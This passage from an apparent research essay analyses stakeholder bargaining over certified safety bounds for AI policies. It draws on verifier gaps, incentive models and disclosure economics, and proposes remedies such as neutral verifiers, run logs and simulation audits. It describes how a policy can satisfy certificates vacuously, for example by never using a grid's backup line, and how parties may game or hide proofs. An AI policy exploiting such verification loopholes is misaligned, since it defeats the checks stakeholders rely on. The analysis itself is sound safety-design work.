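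The earlier method trained on counterexamples, the individual states where the controller fails. Dalrymple lists counterexample-guided training as a possible method for safeguarded policies. But the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that it is hard to get an easily verified model this way alone. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) instead trains a controller and its certificate together.

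Shi and colleagues point out that training could satisfy their condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing, because the score has to decrease only inside it. They add a term to the training objective that rewards a large region. Dalrymple's typical certificate has the same weakness, because it bounds the probability of one condition given another. If the requirement is that hospitals keep their power whenever the grid uses a backup line, a policy can satisfy it by never using the line.

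With several requirements, the bargaining rule also decides where training effort goes. Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the certified gains, so each gain's weight in training is 1 divided by its current size. A requirement with a certified gain of 0.05 gets 10 times the weight of one with 0.50. But if training can't raise the bound on the first requirement, because of a ceiling, for example, this weight has no effect. Under the egalitarian rule, all the effort goes to the requirement with the lowest certified gain, and if training can't raise that gain, improving the others doesn't raise the objective.

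Because all the requirements apply to the same network, restrictions that make one party's requirement easier to verify can also lower the other parties' true scores. In the classifier example, party 1's score is exact from the start, but it falls by 10 percentage points when training makes party 2's requirement provable. The classifier experiments balance only one bound against one exact score, so they don't show how large these losses would be with many requirements.

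### When effort follows the certificate

Some goals have no certificate. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how to pay people for work with such goals. Their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

In a simple version for AI policies, stakeholders hire a developer to work on two requirements, and the verifier can measure progress only on the first. The developer would do some work on both anyway. Let a and b be the extra effort on requirements 1 and 2 beyond that level, where a negative number means less effort. The extra effort costs the developer

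½a² + ½b² + s·a·b,

where s is between 0 and 1 and measures how much work on one requirement raises the cost of work on the other. If the stakeholders pay k per unit of certified progress, the developer maximises k·a minus this cost. Setting the derivatives to zero gives k = a + s·b and 0 = b + s·a, so

a = k/(1 − s²) and b = −s·k/(1 − s²).

Any reward for requirement 1 therefore reduces effort on requirement 2. With s = 0.5 and k = 1, effort on requirement 1 rises by 1.33 and effort on requirement 2 falls by 0.67.

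Suppose a unit of effort is worth v₁ to the stakeholders on requirement 1 and v₂ on requirement 2. The reward that creates the most total value is

k = (v₁ − s·v₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − s²)),

where r is the developer's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement, for instance because proofs succeed or fail by luck. With s = 0.5, the best reward is zero if requirement 2 is worth twice as much as requirement 1, even if the verifier measures requirement 1 perfectly. If s is negative, because work such as improving the world model helps with both, the reward should be higher.

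Stakeholders who bargain only over certified scores can't adjust the reward in this way. The developer gets no reward for work on requirement 2, and the reward for work on requirement 1 depends on the bargaining rule. If the rule sets a pass mark, further certified progress brings no reward once the policy reaches it. If stakeholders then rank the passing policies by best estimates, they also reward work on requirement 2, provided simulation can measure it.

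### Rewording requirements and paying for proofs

Stakeholders can gain by changing what they ask for, even with a perfect verifier. Suppose party 2 replaces its requirement with a stricter one that holds 80% as often under every policy. With the quarter circle of policies and a fallback of (0, 0), this has the same effect as a proportional gap. Exaggerating therefore helps party 2 under the egalitarian rule, hurts it under the utilitarian rule and makes no difference under the other two.

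A party can also reword a requirement to make it easier to prove. In the earlier example of a point on a line, asking for safety over 10 steps instead of 90 raised the certified bound from 0.04 to 0.84, but that guarantee does not cover the other 80 steps.

Parties that can pay for proofs may not want to pay for proofs of their own requirements. Under the egalitarian rule, the constant gap of 0.2 in the earlier comparison raised party 2's true score from 0.707 to 0.800 and lowered party 1's, so party 1 has a reason to fund a better proof of party 2's requirement. A gap of 0.5 would raise party 2's true score to 0.911. With a ceiling, party 2 instead loses from the weak verifier and wants the better proof.

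Party 2 can exploit the constant gap only if it trusts its own estimates. Its guaranteed score is 0.707 when the verifier is exact, but falls to 0.600 with a gap of 0.2 and 0.411 with a gap of 0.5. A party that cares only about guarantees would give something up to close the gap.

The incentives are simpler if the parties choose from a fixed list of policies without lotteries. Under the Nash, egalitarian and utilitarian rules, raising a policy's lower bound on any requirement never makes that policy less likely to win. Each party therefore wants tight bounds on everyone's requirements under its favourite policy and loose bounds under the other policies. In the example with policies A and B, party 1 prefers B, but the Nash rule switches to A once someone proves a bound of about 0.762 for requirement 2 under A. If party 1's engineers found that proof, party 1 would have a reason to hide it.

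### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem in which sellers can hide information but can't lie about it. In Paul Milgrom's 1981 model, the seller with the best product proves its quality. Buyers then know that every silent seller has something worse, so the next best seller also proves its quality, and so on, until buyers treat silence as a sign of the worst quality. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, notes that most theories of disclosure predict that people will reveal everything when they can make credible announcements.

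Bargaining over lower bounds applies this inference automatically, because a requirement without a proof has a bound of 0. A party has no reason to hide a higher bound that would help it.

Silence is less damaging when others judge by estimates and can't tell whether a party has anything to reveal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers keep some forecasts to themselves. Suppose a policy's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and there is a 75% chance that a party knows it and can prove it. If the party says nothing, the others assign the average score they would expect from silence. The party then reveals the score only if it is above some threshold t, which must equal that average:

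t = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × t × t/2) / (0.25 + 0.75t).

The solution is t = 1/3, so the party hides any lower score. If there is a 99% chance that the party has a proof, the threshold falls to about 0.09. Even if the party certainly has a proof, it hides scores below 0.2 when revealing the proof would harm it as much as losing 0.1 of the score. A grid company might face such harm if the proof exposed trade secrets or weak points in its network.

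These models assume that a high score helps. Under the egalitarian rule with a constant gap, a party benefits from looking worse off than it is, so it may stay silent about a high score. The others should suspect that its requirement holds more often than the certificate suggests. To show that it is badly off, the party would need to publish an upper bound. Milgrom's argument then works in the other direction. The parties with the lowest upper bounds publish them first, and a missing upper bound suggests a high score.

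### Remedies

A *neutral verifier*, which applies the same methods and budget to everyone's requirements, would stop parties from choosing which proofs to pursue. The classifier results suggest this makes a difference. On handwritten digits with large pixel changes, published results put MTL-IBP 0.52 percentage points ahead of IBP in certified accuracy. When *CTBENCH* used one verifier and tuned both methods carefully, the lead shrank to 0.10 points. On CIFAR-10 with small changes, the lead fell only from 10.4 points to 8.4.

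Treating parties equally is hard because certified scores depend on how thoroughly a method is tuned. Kaulen and colleagues tuned one method more thoroughly than *CTBENCH* had, raising its certified accuracy from 57.1% to 60.9% and its ordinary accuracy from 67.6% to 76.3%. A neutral verifier could easily give one party's requirement too little attention in the same way, without meaning to. The verifier might not need much computing time, though. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10, the best combinations stayed the same, while total verification time for MTL-IBP fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

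The neutral verifier should also publish a log of every run, including failures and runs that parties pay for. In Dye's model, a party can stay silent because others are unsure whether it has anything to disclose. The log reduces that doubt, although a party could still run its own verifier in secret. Developers could also still train for the neutral verifier's particular weaknesses. Certifying with a different method from the one used in training helps, and the classifier benchmarks already do this.

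Fixing requirements before verification prevents parties from choosing the wording that gets the most useful score. But people often notice mistakes in a requirement only after seeing what a policy does, and Dalrymple wants stakeholders to write new specifications when shortfalls appear. The parties could allow changes, have the verifier recheck every policy, and publish the results under both wordings. They would also have to fix the requirements before any party can exaggerate its demands in anticipation of the egalitarian rule, which may be impossible if the rule is already known.

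Publishing the gaps between certified bounds and true satisfaction probabilities would show who benefits from weak proofs. The parties don't know the true probabilities, so in practice they would publish the certified interval and a best estimate. If party 2's lower bound is 0.60 and its estimate is 0.80, party 1 can ask for more work on that proof before they settle. The parties should agree in advance how large a gap requires more work, because otherwise whoever gains from the gap can refuse.

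Simulation audits can provide the estimates. With 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.05 at 99% confidence, so an audit that finds a gap of 0.20 puts the true gap at about 0.15 or more. An audit can also compare a policy before and after certified training, including on goals without certificates. It reveals little about disasters too rare to appear in the runs.

An audit that uses the agreed world model repeats that model's mistakes, so it won't catch a policy that exploits them, though an audit with a separately built model might. Dalrymple also plans for people to review sample runs and try to make the system fail, and for monitors to check after deployment whether incoming data match the model. A reviewer could notice in the sample runs that the grid never uses its backup line, even if every certificate is valid.
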